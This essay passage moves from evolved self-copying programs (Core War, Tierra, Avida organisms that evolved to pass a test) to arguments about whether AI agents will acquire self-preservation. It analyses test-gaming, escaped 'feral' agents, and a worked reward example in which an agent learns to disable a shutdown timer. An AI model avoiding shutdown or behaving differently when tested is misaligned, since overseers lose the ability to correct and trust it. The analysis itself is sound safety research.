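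### One warrior for each opponent, or one for all

In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 attempts at improvement per opponent. Of the 294, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. Most of the evolved warriors were specialists, like Andersen's Rave-killer, and the average one defeated or tied with only 27.9 percent of the human-written warriors.

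Without evolution, a warrior the language model wrote in one attempt defeated 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average, and a set of eight attempts together defeated 22.1 percent. The evolved set defeated 89.1 percent, not counting ties. Kumar and colleagues credit evolution with the improvement, but some of it may come from the number of attempts, since the evolved set came from 294,000 altered warriors and the comparison set had only eight. Having the model write 1,000 new warriors from scratch for each opponent and keeping the best would have separated the two effects.

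The longer experiment had 96 runs that began with different human-written warriors. After each round, Kumar and colleagues tested the new champion against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share it defeated or tied, which they call its generality. Average generality rose over the rounds, whether a new warrior faced only the latest champion or the last ten. One warrior from these experiments, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, defeated 80.13 percent of the human-written warriors. Facing ten past champions instead of one led to 77 percent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

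The champions of separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, measured by how well they did against each human-written opponent, but their source code did not become more alike. The convergence in behaviour is weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. According to their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The highest-scoring warriors tended to start many processes, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every one. Among warriors with few processes, the better ones spread through more of the core. Both features keep a warrior alive, and the score selected for both. Kumar and colleagues caution that they averaged scores earned against different opponents, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

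### What the language model brought with it

Unlike random mutation, a language model can draw on human strategies, and its training text may well have described bombers. The model's instructions in *Digital Red Queen* also contained a short manual of Redcode and several well-known warriors as examples. In the longer runs, each round's grid started with the earlier champions, the first of which a person wrote. One evolved warrior combines copying itself with bombing, two strategies that players have used since the 1980s. Nobody at MIT or Sakana AI wrote that warrior, but its parts may descend from human designs through the model's training text, the example warriors or the first champion.

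The 1.7 percent is some evidence against a large contribution from memory, because a model that could reproduce good warriors from memory would have done better on its own. But even rough knowledge of what bombers and papers look like makes an edit far more likely to work than a random one, which is why Kumar and colleagues used a language model. They consider such knowledge crucial when most possible programs don't run at all.

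This makes the convergence harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues think it is probably due to selection for what works, as when insects and mammals separately evolved eyes. But the same model, given the same instructions, made the changes in all 96 runs, so if it has a bias towards certain changes, that bias will have pushed every run towards them. The bias could then change the warriors much as faulty copying shrank the Rapi virus, and it would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

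*Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) excludes human designs more strictly. Its programs, which compete in a related game, begin as random assembly code, and the system that evolves them has no access to the code of known winners. People supply only the goal of defeating the opponents and a grammar that keeps each program valid.

A simpler check for *Digital Red Queen* would have the language model make the same number of changes but choose at random which warriors to keep. If the runs still became more alike, and their warriors still started more and more processes, selection on the score couldn't be the reason. Kumar and colleagues report no such run.

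## Experiments in which copying itself is the test

Researchers in artificial life have also built systems that, unlike the Core War experiments, do not score the programs. The programs must copy themselves using limited, shared memory and processor time, and those that make more working copies become more common.

The experimenter still chooses which instructions the programs can use, how often errors occur, how to divide processor time, and what happens when memory is full. These rules affect which programs do well, but none specifies a behaviour that the programs are supposed to evolve.

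### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Its machine language has only 32 different instructions, and Ray designed it to tolerate random changes better than ordinary machine code does. For example, a jump instruction specifies its destination with a pattern instead of an address. The jump is followed by a short sequence of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written here as 0 and 1, and the computer looks nearby for the opposite sequence. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110.

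Ray wrote one self-copying program, which he called the ancestor, and put a single copy of it in the memory. It is 80 instructions long, and 48 of these are do-nothing instructions that mark places in the code. It works as follows:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
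3. It calls its copying procedure, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a simulated processor of its own. Then it goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813. Any program can read or run the code in another program's block, but cannot write to it.

The computer runs the programs in turn, and Ray could decide how a program's length affects how long its turn lasts. Suppose a turn lasts for a number of instructions proportional to Lᵏ, where L is the program's length and k is a setting. Copying takes a number of instructions roughly proportional to L, so a program makes copies at a rate roughly proportional to Lᵏ⁻¹. If k is 0, all programs get equal turns, and one with 40 instructions copies itself about twice as fast as one with 80. If k is 1, length doesn't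 affect the rate. If k is 2, the 80-instruction program copies itself about twice as fast as the 40-instruction one.

When the memory is about 80 percent full, the computer starts deleting programs from the front of a queue, which new programs join at the back. A program moves forward one place when it makes an error, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. It can move back one place by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. The computer therefore tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

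Tierra is designed to introduce random errors. It flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes, which Ray says prevents any program from being immortal. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copies, so between 3 and 8 percent of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error.

### What evolved from the ancestor

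The ancestor and its copies, some 375 programs in all, filled the memory after about 400,000 instructions. From then on, a typical program made one copy of itself before the computer deleted it.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray explains how a single flipped bit can produce one. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation turns the 1100 into 1110, the program finds an end marker too early, calculates its length as 45 instead of 80, and copies only its first 45 instructions. The resulting parasite has no copying procedure. When it calls for one, the computer searches the surrounding memory, and if a complete program is within range, the parasite uses that program's procedure to copy itself.

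Apart from the flipped bit, the parasite's 45 instructions are exactly as Ray wrote them, but he didn't plan the way it gets copied. Someone who found the parasite without knowing its history could reasonably conclude that a person had written it, or that it was a damaged fragment.

Parasites competed with their hosts for space but did not damage them directly. In runs that favoured short programs, they also copied themselves faster than their hosts did. When hosts became scarce, more of the parasites' calls failed. These errors moved the parasites up the deletion queue, and the hosts recovered. Other kinds of program then evolved in response.

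| Length in instructions | Where it came from | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ray wrote it | Uses its own copying procedure |
| 45 | Evolved | Uses a neighbour's copying procedure |
| 79 | Evolved | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Evolved | Parasite that can live among resistant hosts |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Evolved | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
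| 61 | Evolved | Copies itself only when similar programs are next to it |
| 27 | Evolved | Takes control as it passes between two 61-instruction programs |

Ray tested some of these relationships by turning mutation off and running particular programs together. The 45-instruction parasite soon died out among resistant hosts of length 79. He also tried 15 parasites of length 51 against the same hosts, and only one could survive.

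The altered 80-instruction program, which Ray called a hyper-parasite, exploits the parasites. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's position and length into the parasite's processor, which then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of closely related programs. The 61-instruction programs evolved in these communities and rely on a neighbour's code to find their own beginnings, which lets them use shorter markers.

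Ray's later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that evolving programs improved the efficiency of their code by a factor of 5.75 within a few hours. Some did this by "unrolling the loop", a technique that programmers also use. They copied several instructions on each pass through the copying loop, and so spent less time checking whether they had finished.

### Systems without a written ancestor

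Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor, so Tierra can't show whether self-copying would have arisen without him. In *Core-evolution* (1989), Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues had already started with random code. Their system, now usually called Coreworld, was based on Core War. They filled a ring of 3,584 cells with random Redcode instructions and let up to 220 processes run at once. Copying sometimes changed an instruction at random, and new processes occasionally started at random places.

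Warriors from Core War tournaments and programs the researchers wrote were too brittle to last in these conditions. In runs that began from a random start, the survivors were usually loops. In one run, after about 96 million instructions, 212 of the 220 possible processes were stuck on single instructions that jump to themselves. Such a process can run indefinitely without leaving any copies. Andersen's warriors had settled into similar loops because his score rewarded survival, but Coreworld had no score.

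The researchers started some runs with a hand-written self-copying program of eight instructions. Its copies soon broke, but some of the fragments went on copying single instructions around the ring. In some of these runs, large areas filled up with just two instructions, MOV and SPL. There, a MOV usually copies another MOV or an SPL, and the SPLs start new processes to run these instructions, so the mixture soon overwrites any damage.

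Rasmussen and colleagues point out that this mixture keeps roughly the same ingredients as it spreads, but their order changes, so it doesn't make a true copy of itself. The mixture persists very well even though no individual program does. They also admit that they had to some extent "designed" the first stage by supplying the eight-instruction program.

In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) produced self-copying programs from random instructions. Their system, Amoeba, resembles Tierra but has no write protection. First, some instructions became more common than others. Short sequences then spread through the memory, and some of these combined into programs that could copy themselves.

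The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited number of steps, and splits it back into two. The running code can overwrite either half. The system has no separate step for adding or deleting programs, so a program can copy itself only by overwriting its partner.

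They ran each of four versions 1,000 times and counted the runs in which self-copying programs took over.

| Version | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one working replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

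Programs can produce a replicator just by overwriting one another, as happened in the runs without mutation. Even a working replicator needs luck to take over, since nearly four out of five runs that started with one had no takeover within 128 epochs. When a lone replicator is placed second in a pair, which happens half the time, the code in front of it may run first and destroy it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded from their results as a whole that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. But they could detect a replicator only after it had spread, so they couldn't measure its appearance separately from its spread. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, built a detector that tests individual programs. The version of the system they studied produced its first replicator after about 5 million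 tests. Finding one by drawing completely random programs took 29 million tests, but only 450,000 if half the bytes in each program were instructions.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs isn't an unusually good way of finding replicators. That conclusion depends on choosing the bytes well. When they changed 1 percent of bytes at a time and made every byte value equally likely, the search took about 440 million tests. In another experiment, they stopped programs from building complex sequences out of copied pieces, and replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Chance may therefore be enough to explain how the first replicator appeared, but the replicator became common by copying itself.

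### The Avida organisms that passed a test

Avida, another system of this kind, starts with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Its digital organisms get extra processor time if they carry out certain calculations. They still have to copy themselves, so Avida combines selection by copying with rewards that the experimenter chooses.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes Charles Ofria's account of trying to study how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Improvements in copying speed would have confused his results, so he had the system pause after every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

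Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then, in the main environment, copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

In the anecdote, this behaviour is compared to playing dead in front of a predator. Selection can produce it even in organisms that cannot tell they are being tested. There are four possible kinds of mutant.

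| Faster than its parent on the test inputs? | Faster on ordinary inputs? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The system deletes it |
| Yes | No | The system deletes it |
| No | No | It stays but has no advantage |
| No | Yes | It stays and spreads |

A mutant can both survive the test and spread only if it copies itself slowly on the test inputs and quickly on ordinary ones. An instruction that makes copying depend on an input is enough. Mutations produce such instructions by chance, along with many useless ones, and Ofria's test removed the faster organisms that lacked them. The organism doesn't need to represent the test, the experimenter or its own deletion.

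Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-increasing calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing.

A lineage risks elimination only when a mutation triggers a test, so extra surviving copies in later generations can make up for a high failure rate. Suppose an ordinary organism leaves an average of one surviving copy per generation and a mutant that passes the test leaves 1.5. If half of the mutants pass and no further mutations occur, each original mutant has an average of 0.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 29, descendants after ten generations, compared with one for an ordinary organism.

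Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

A similar behaviour evolved in a system that wasn't trying to suppress fast copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. Before a program can interact with another and perhaps copy itself, the system gives it a mathematical problem. A program that fails has a 30 percent chance of interacting. One that succeeds has a chance of

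1 − C × k / 512

where k is the number of steps it used and C sets the size of the penalty for slow programs. With C at 0.3, a program that takes 256 steps has an 85 percent chance, and one that takes 32 steps has a 98 percent chance.

Any copying code that runs during this test wastes steps. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt early during the test but not during interactions. They distinguished the two only by checking whether one number in the processor was zero. The system set this number to zero for every interaction, but it was nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible test inputs. The behaviour appeared more often as the penalty increased.

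### Why the lineage matters more than the individual

In selection by copying, a program's own survival matters only through its effect on how many copies the program leaves. Whether a long life is an advantage can depend on how much room there is for new copies. Suppose one program lasts indefinitely and makes a copy every fourth round, while another makes two copies every round and then disappears. If there is plenty of room, after 12 rounds there are 8 programs in the long-lived line and 4,096 in the short-lived one. If only half of all new copies find room, the short-lived line stays at an average of one program, while the long-lived line grows to an average of about 3.4.

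Many of the programs that did well in Tierra look poorly equipped to survive as individuals. They were short-lived, and some had lost code that their ancestor needed. A single ancestor could fill an empty memory with its descendants. The 45-instruction parasite and the 61-instruction program would each leave no descendants if alone, but they spread because they usually had suitable neighbours.

Selection can also favour an instruction that destroys the program containing it. Suppose a damaged program can expect to leave 0.1 more working copies, but if it deletes itself, the free memory lets a neighbour make one extra copy. Biologists use Hamilton's rule to work out when such a sacrifice pays. The instruction spreads if

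r × b > c

where c is the number of copies the program gives up, b is the number its neighbour gains, and r measures how much more likely the neighbour is than a random program to carry the same instruction. It runs from 0, for no more likely, to 1, for certain. Here c is 0.1 and b is 1, so r has to be more than 0.1. Neighbours that are recent copies of one another could easily meet this condition.

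Protective features also evolve when they help a program leave more copies. The resistant hosts in Tierra are one example. *Computational Life* reports another, from a version in which all the code sits on one long tape and the computer starts running it at random points. The replicators that evolved there often had a long stretch of nonfunctional code in front of the part that did the copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this is probably because starting in the middle of the working part usually causes an error, and the extra code makes that less likely. The extra code also takes up space, so the replicator makes fewer copies.

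Selection can favor a trait that later leads to a lineage's extinction. In two of Ray's long runs, programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and then the whole population died out. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged. Copies of the ancestor contained an average of 0.03 to 0.08 copying errors each, but at the same rate, copies of a 1,400-instruction program would contain between 0.56 and 1.4. The longer programs had become common because they did well at the time, but Ray suggests that they could probably no longer copy themselves accurately enough.

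These experiments provide good evidence that some features became common because they helped lineages persist, but no evidence of a self-preservation drive, because the defences that evolved were narrow. The Avida organisms responded to particular inputs, and some hosts in Tierra resisted particular parasites.

### How much the experimenter's rules decide

A sceptic might object that these results reflect the designers' rules rather than selection. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) notes that self-reproduction was built into Tierra and Avida. It was not built into the experiments in *Computational Life*, but *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter in those experiments, which determines what each instruction does, is fixed.

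Whether replicators appear can depend on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, and saw no replicators arise from random code in billions of executions. When they added a replicator they had written, its copies often took over. The shortest one they could write was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to appear by chance. However, a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator produced none either.

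Ray's settings had a similar influence in Tierra. His deletion queue made old programs more likely to die, which partly explains why programs there had short lives. Small parasites multiplied when he gave short programs an advantage. When he favoured long ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they exceeded 23,000.

The order of events can affect which programs spread. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave random Z80 programs an instruction that steals energy from a partner and wastes a fifth of what it takes. Most of the replicators that evolved didn't use it. To find out why, the researchers built a simpler model in which every program either cooperates or steals, and the one with more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. Programs that steal took over when the model compared energy after the stealing, while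 those that cooperate took over when it compared energy beforehand, although the gains and losses from stealing were the same in both cases.

The best reply to the sceptic is that rules can make an outcome possible without specifying it. Ray let programs run one another's code, but he didn't write parasites, resistance to them, or programs that exploited the parasites. Ofria's rule was supposed to stop copying rates from rising, but organisms evolved that got round it.

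There is also some evidence that evolution can reach a similar result by different routes. In the Z80 experiments, the first successful replicators used a long chain of instructions that filled the whole program. Later ones used LDIR, a single instruction that copies a block of memory, and tolerated mutations better. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a copying loop based on another instruction, LDD. Programs with this loop took over much more slowly, and in runs without the mathematical problems they had not fully replaced the earlier kind of replicator after ten million epochs.

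Jha and colleagues also let their model programs inherit the order of events. Cooperators then took over whenever mutual stealing reduced the total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even when stealing increased it. But the researchers had supplied the three orders that a program could inherit, so the sceptic could raise the same objection.

The reply works well for parasites and for the organisms that passed Ofria's test, because nobody planned them. It works much less well for the length and lifespan of programs, which depended heavily on how Ray allocated time and deleted programs. To predict whether programs that copy themselves and evolve will also protect themselves, we therefore need to know how their environment rewards a program that stays and one that leaves copies and disappears.

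## What the evidence allows us to infer about AI agents

Viruses that survive deletion and digital organisms that get round tests may seem to tell us something about AI agents, which are programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. The tempting argument has four steps:

1. Self-replicating code persists.
2. It persists because selection favoured features that keep it going.
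3. AI agents are under selection too.
4. Therefore, AI agents will acquire self-preservation drives.

The self-replicating programs that persisted are mainly the ones people remember. Most known viruses never turned up on the PCs that IBM monitored, and tournament warriors soon broke down in Coreworld. Selection produced the hosts in Tierra that resisted parasites, but a programmer almost certainly wrote Brain's stealth routines. For most macro viruses, nobody has the counts needed to tell whether selection produced the traits that helped them persist.

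The experiments also don't fully support the conclusion. Selection in Tierra and Avida produced narrow defences, and often favoured lineages whose individual members soon died. But this is weak evidence about AI agents, because an 80-instruction program can't represent its own future. Whatever selection favoured, such a program couldn't have had much of a drive to survive. Animals are a better precedent. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) accept that an instinct for self-preservation raises an animal's fitness in nearly all circumstances, with exceptions such as insects that die defending their hive. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI agents undergo the kind of selection that animals did.

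### Training compared with replication

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a set of numbers that can run to billions in a large language model. Developers usually set them by gradient descent. The training program runs the model on some examples and measures its error, which for a language model is how badly it predicted the next piece of text. It then works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly. For a single weight w, the rule is

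new w = w − η × slope

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the slope is the rate at which the error rises as w increases. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², so the slope is 2 × (w − 3). If w starts at 1 and η is 0.1, the slope is −4 and the new weight is 1.4. The next step takes it to 1.72, and later ones bring it close to 3.

The training program overwrote the model that had a weight of 1 with an adjusted version, and no rival displaced the original. In the Price equation, this is a population of one that leaves one successor. The covariance term is always zero for a single program, so the whole change of 0.4 falls under the transmission term, as would any change a programmer made by hand.

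Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is closer to selection, because the attempts vary and the more successful behaviour becomes more common. But it becomes more common within a single model, which does none of the copying. The model also gains nothing by preserving its present weights, which training keeps changing. Training favours staying switched on only if doing so raises the reward.

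Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about successive products. When they wrote, people fully controlled which AI systems were developed and which reached the market. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

A model that already wanted to preserve itself and understood what training would do to it might be able to influence its own training by behaving well to avoid being changed. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent would probably try this, but point out that the explanation presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They are right that deception can't explain how the first selfish drive arose, but it could still protect a drive that had arisen in some other way.

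### Where selection does act on AI

Developers often train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that scores best on their tests. This is selection on a set score, as in Core War, but there is usually much less of it. Picking the best of eight versions is one choice, whereas Perry's algorithm chose new parents in every generation. If a version that avoids shutdown finishes more tasks, the developer may choose it without knowing why it did well. Adding a test for shutdown avoidance would help, but it could favour a version that behaves differently during the test, as Ofria's Avida organisms did.

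Companies and users keep some AI models and drop others. Engineers supply most of the variation among these models, so this process resembles selection among computer viruses that people wrote. AI agents most resemble digital organisms when researchers evolve whole populations of them, although the researchers still decide when to start and stop the process.

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the best-known case that selection will shape AI. He argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in fitness. He defines an AI's fitness as how widely it propagates, and replaces heredity with "retention", which requires new models to resemble earlier ones but doesn't require reproduction. A new model will resemble earlier ones if its developers reuse an architecture or training data, or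 if it learns to imitate an older model. He is right that natural selection requires only these three conditions, but we can't infer from them alone which traits will spread.

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour self-preservation in AIs. He imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another that an organisation has built into its daily operations and would find hard to remove. People are more likely to deactivate the first, leaving the second to propagate. He adds that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". That is too strong, because customers may prefer a product they can easily get rid of.

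Suppose one AI is easy to remove, another is hard to remove, and each starts with 100 installations. Every year, the easy one loses 20 percent of its installations and gains 50 percent, while the hard one loses 5 percent and gains 10 percent. After five years, the easy one has 371 installations and the hard one has 128. If neither then gains new customers because the market is full, the hard one overtakes the easy one seven years later. As with the long-lived and short-lived programs, the result depends on how much room there is for new copies.

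Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for any AI whose behaviour helps its own information to spread, often to the detriment of others, whether or not it intends this. An AI that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. He says that selfishness need not involve self-preservation, because an agent may sacrifice itself for others that carry similar information. If his argument succeeds, we should therefore expect AIs that are hard to get rid of, but not necessarily ones with a self-preservation drive.

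He does expect many AIs to develop self-preserving behaviour. In his sketch of how this might happen, they do so because an AI has to keep functioning to achieve its goals. An agent can have an instrumental reason like this without any history of selection.

### Breeders, markets and escaped agents

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development so far is more like domestication, in which people control reproduction. Dogs meet the conditions for natural selection just as wolves do, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality. But if developers want docile AIs and control which ones get copied, selection should favour docility.

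Hendrycks anticipated this reply. He doubts that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is useful, because companies can't choose freely. A developer who rejects a selfish but effective AI may lose to one who accepts it, so the market effectively does the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can favour safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They grant that AI has far more uses than an aircraft, so regulators have more kinds of failure to anticipate, and that its developers understand much less of how it works. But breeders also shaped animals and crops without knowing about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

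The comparison with airlines works best for traits that customers notice and dislike. Crashes are easy to notice, and so are agents that openly refuse to stop, but a company may not realize how dependent it has become on an agent until it tries to switch the agent off. Customers could therefore reject AIs that resist shutdown while buying more of those that are expensive to replace. Hendrycks's argument is stronger for persistence through customer dependence than for a self-preservation drive.

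The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of how AIs reproduce. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect some to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current trends may soon produce AI capable of evolving.

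Such AI would also have a better source of variation than Flibi's random changes. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, evolvable AI could improve itself by design and pass on what it had acquired. The technology site Stuff reports that a language model might do this by predicting which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code for them. Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, and want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

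Boudry replied to them in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), arguing that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. He also considers natural selection a better-established route to selfish AI than instrumental reasons, because we know selection has produced selfish creatures.

Selection can also favour short-lived programs, as it did in Tierra. An escaped agent that could copy itself in seconds might spread fastest without defending any particular copy. It would still be hard to eradicate, because somebody would have to find every copy.

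### Reasons to survive that need no selection

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including self-preservation, "unless explicitly counteracted". An agent that isn't running can't pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. This applies whether or not the agent descends from earlier ones, so the history of computer viruses neither supports nor weakens Omohundro's argument.

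The argument applies only if the agent has a goal that depends on what happens later, understands that a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and has some way of preventing one without unacceptable drawbacks. A virus that hides from a scanner meets none of these conditions, because it has no goal of its own.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but the instrumental reasons for them can be temporary. An agent whose only goal is to deliver one parcel has a reason to keep running until the parcel arrives and none afterwards. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page defending this kind of argument, compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost every driver has to do sometimes, whatever the destination. But a driver with half a tank and two miles to go has no reason to stop for fuel. An agent told to make as much money as possible, however, might always have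 a reason to keep running.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Thorstad also separates the two in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow gives the example that being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that would benefit from staying on may still find that preventing a shutdown is not worth the effort or risk.

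Gallow then asks what we could expect a superintelligent agent called Sia to do if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies her desires. Each number has the same average, is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others. Sia judges an act by its expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the act is to bring about each world.

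On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If her only options are to allow a shutdown or to prevent it, the chance that she prevents it is one half.

With three or more options, some acts are more likely than others to come out best. If the random numbers also follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

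where each p is the probability of one world if Sia performs the act. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. This needn't help her survive, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying on.

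Gallow finds that Sia has two other biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second can favour survival, though it isn't a bias towards survival itself. Suppose a shutdown leads to one known outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose any of four others with no penalty. If her desires for all five are random in the same way, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she stays on with a probability of 80 percent. The figure depends heavily on how many outcomes we count and whether she can reach them. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

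Gallow's assumption that desires are random is easier to dispute than his mathematics. In an online reply to critics, he says he would expect objections to this assumption, but he asks which probabilities he should use instead. Part of the answer may be that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, a point he mentions but sets aside. If the task takes three days, the agent has a reason to stay on for three days, so the even odds are too low. Once it has finished, it no longer has that reason, and the odds may be too high.

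*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal study of power-seeking, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. For other agents, we need to know what they were trained to do and what their training rewarded.

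### How a reward can favour avoiding shutdown

A hypothetical agent practises a task thousands of times. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. In half of the runs, a timer shuts it down before it can finish. The agent can leave the timer on or disable it at the start of a run, which guarantees that it finishes but reduces its reward by 0.1.

Accepting the shutdown earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Disabling the timer earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the agent disables the timer in a fraction p of its runs, its average reward is 0.5 + 0.4p, so training will tend to increase p. The agent learns to prevent its own shutdown even though nobody told it to, no copies competed, and survival isn't part of the reward.

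Now suppose the developer also gives a reward of 1 for interrupted runs. Accepting the shutdown then earns 1 while disabling the timer still earns 0.9, so training will tend to reduce p.

| Payment for an interrupted run | Accept the shutdown | Disable the timer | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Disabling the timer |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Accepting the shutdown |

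In general, avoiding shutdown pays if

q × (1 − s) > c

where q is the chance of a shutdown, s is the payment for an interrupted run, and c is the cost of avoidance. Core War scoring has a similar effect, since the points for a tie determine whether an attack is worth the risk.

The new reward immediately removes the advantage of disabling the timer, but the behaviour may take longer to disappear. An agent that almost always disables the timer rarely receives the reward for accepting a shutdown. The difference in reward is also smaller than before, at 0.1 instead of 0.4. If an agent had never tried disabling the timer, training would have had no such behaviour to reinforce.

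Too large a reward for interrupted runs can also train an agent to cause its own shutdown. If the agent succeeds in only 80 percent of its uninterrupted runs, a reward of 1 for being shut down is more than it can expect from carrying on. A reward of 0.8 avoids this, because the agent then gains nothing by causing a shutdown. An agent that accepts shutdowns receives 0.8 on average, compared with 0.7 if it disables the timer.

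The reward doesn't determine exactly what the agent learns. The agent would earn 0.9 here with either a habit of disabling this one timer or a general disposition to stay switched on, and the two would lead to different behavior only in other situations.

### Telling the sources apart

An agent may also persist because someone instructed it to, or because it imitates human writing. A language model learns from text in which people beg for their lives and fictional computers refuse to be switched off, and it may write similar things in similar situations. Hendrycks points out that users are more likely to preserve an AI that says "please don't turn me off!", whether or not it is sentient. If they do, a plea that the AI learned by imitation will persist because users kept the AI that made it.

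We would expect a different result from each source of persistence if we changed one thing about the agent. In the table below, staying on doesn't help the agent achieve the new goal, and the new instruction no longer tells it to keep running. The changes in the last two columns require further training or a new model. One is to reward interrupted runs fairly, and the other is to leave out training text about resisting death or shutdown. Each prediction assumes that the persistence has only one source.

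| Source of persistence | New goal | New instruction | New reward | New training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Continues while the instruction remains | Stops | Little change | Little change |
| Reward for finishing | Habit may continue | Habit may continue | Fades as training goes on | Little change |
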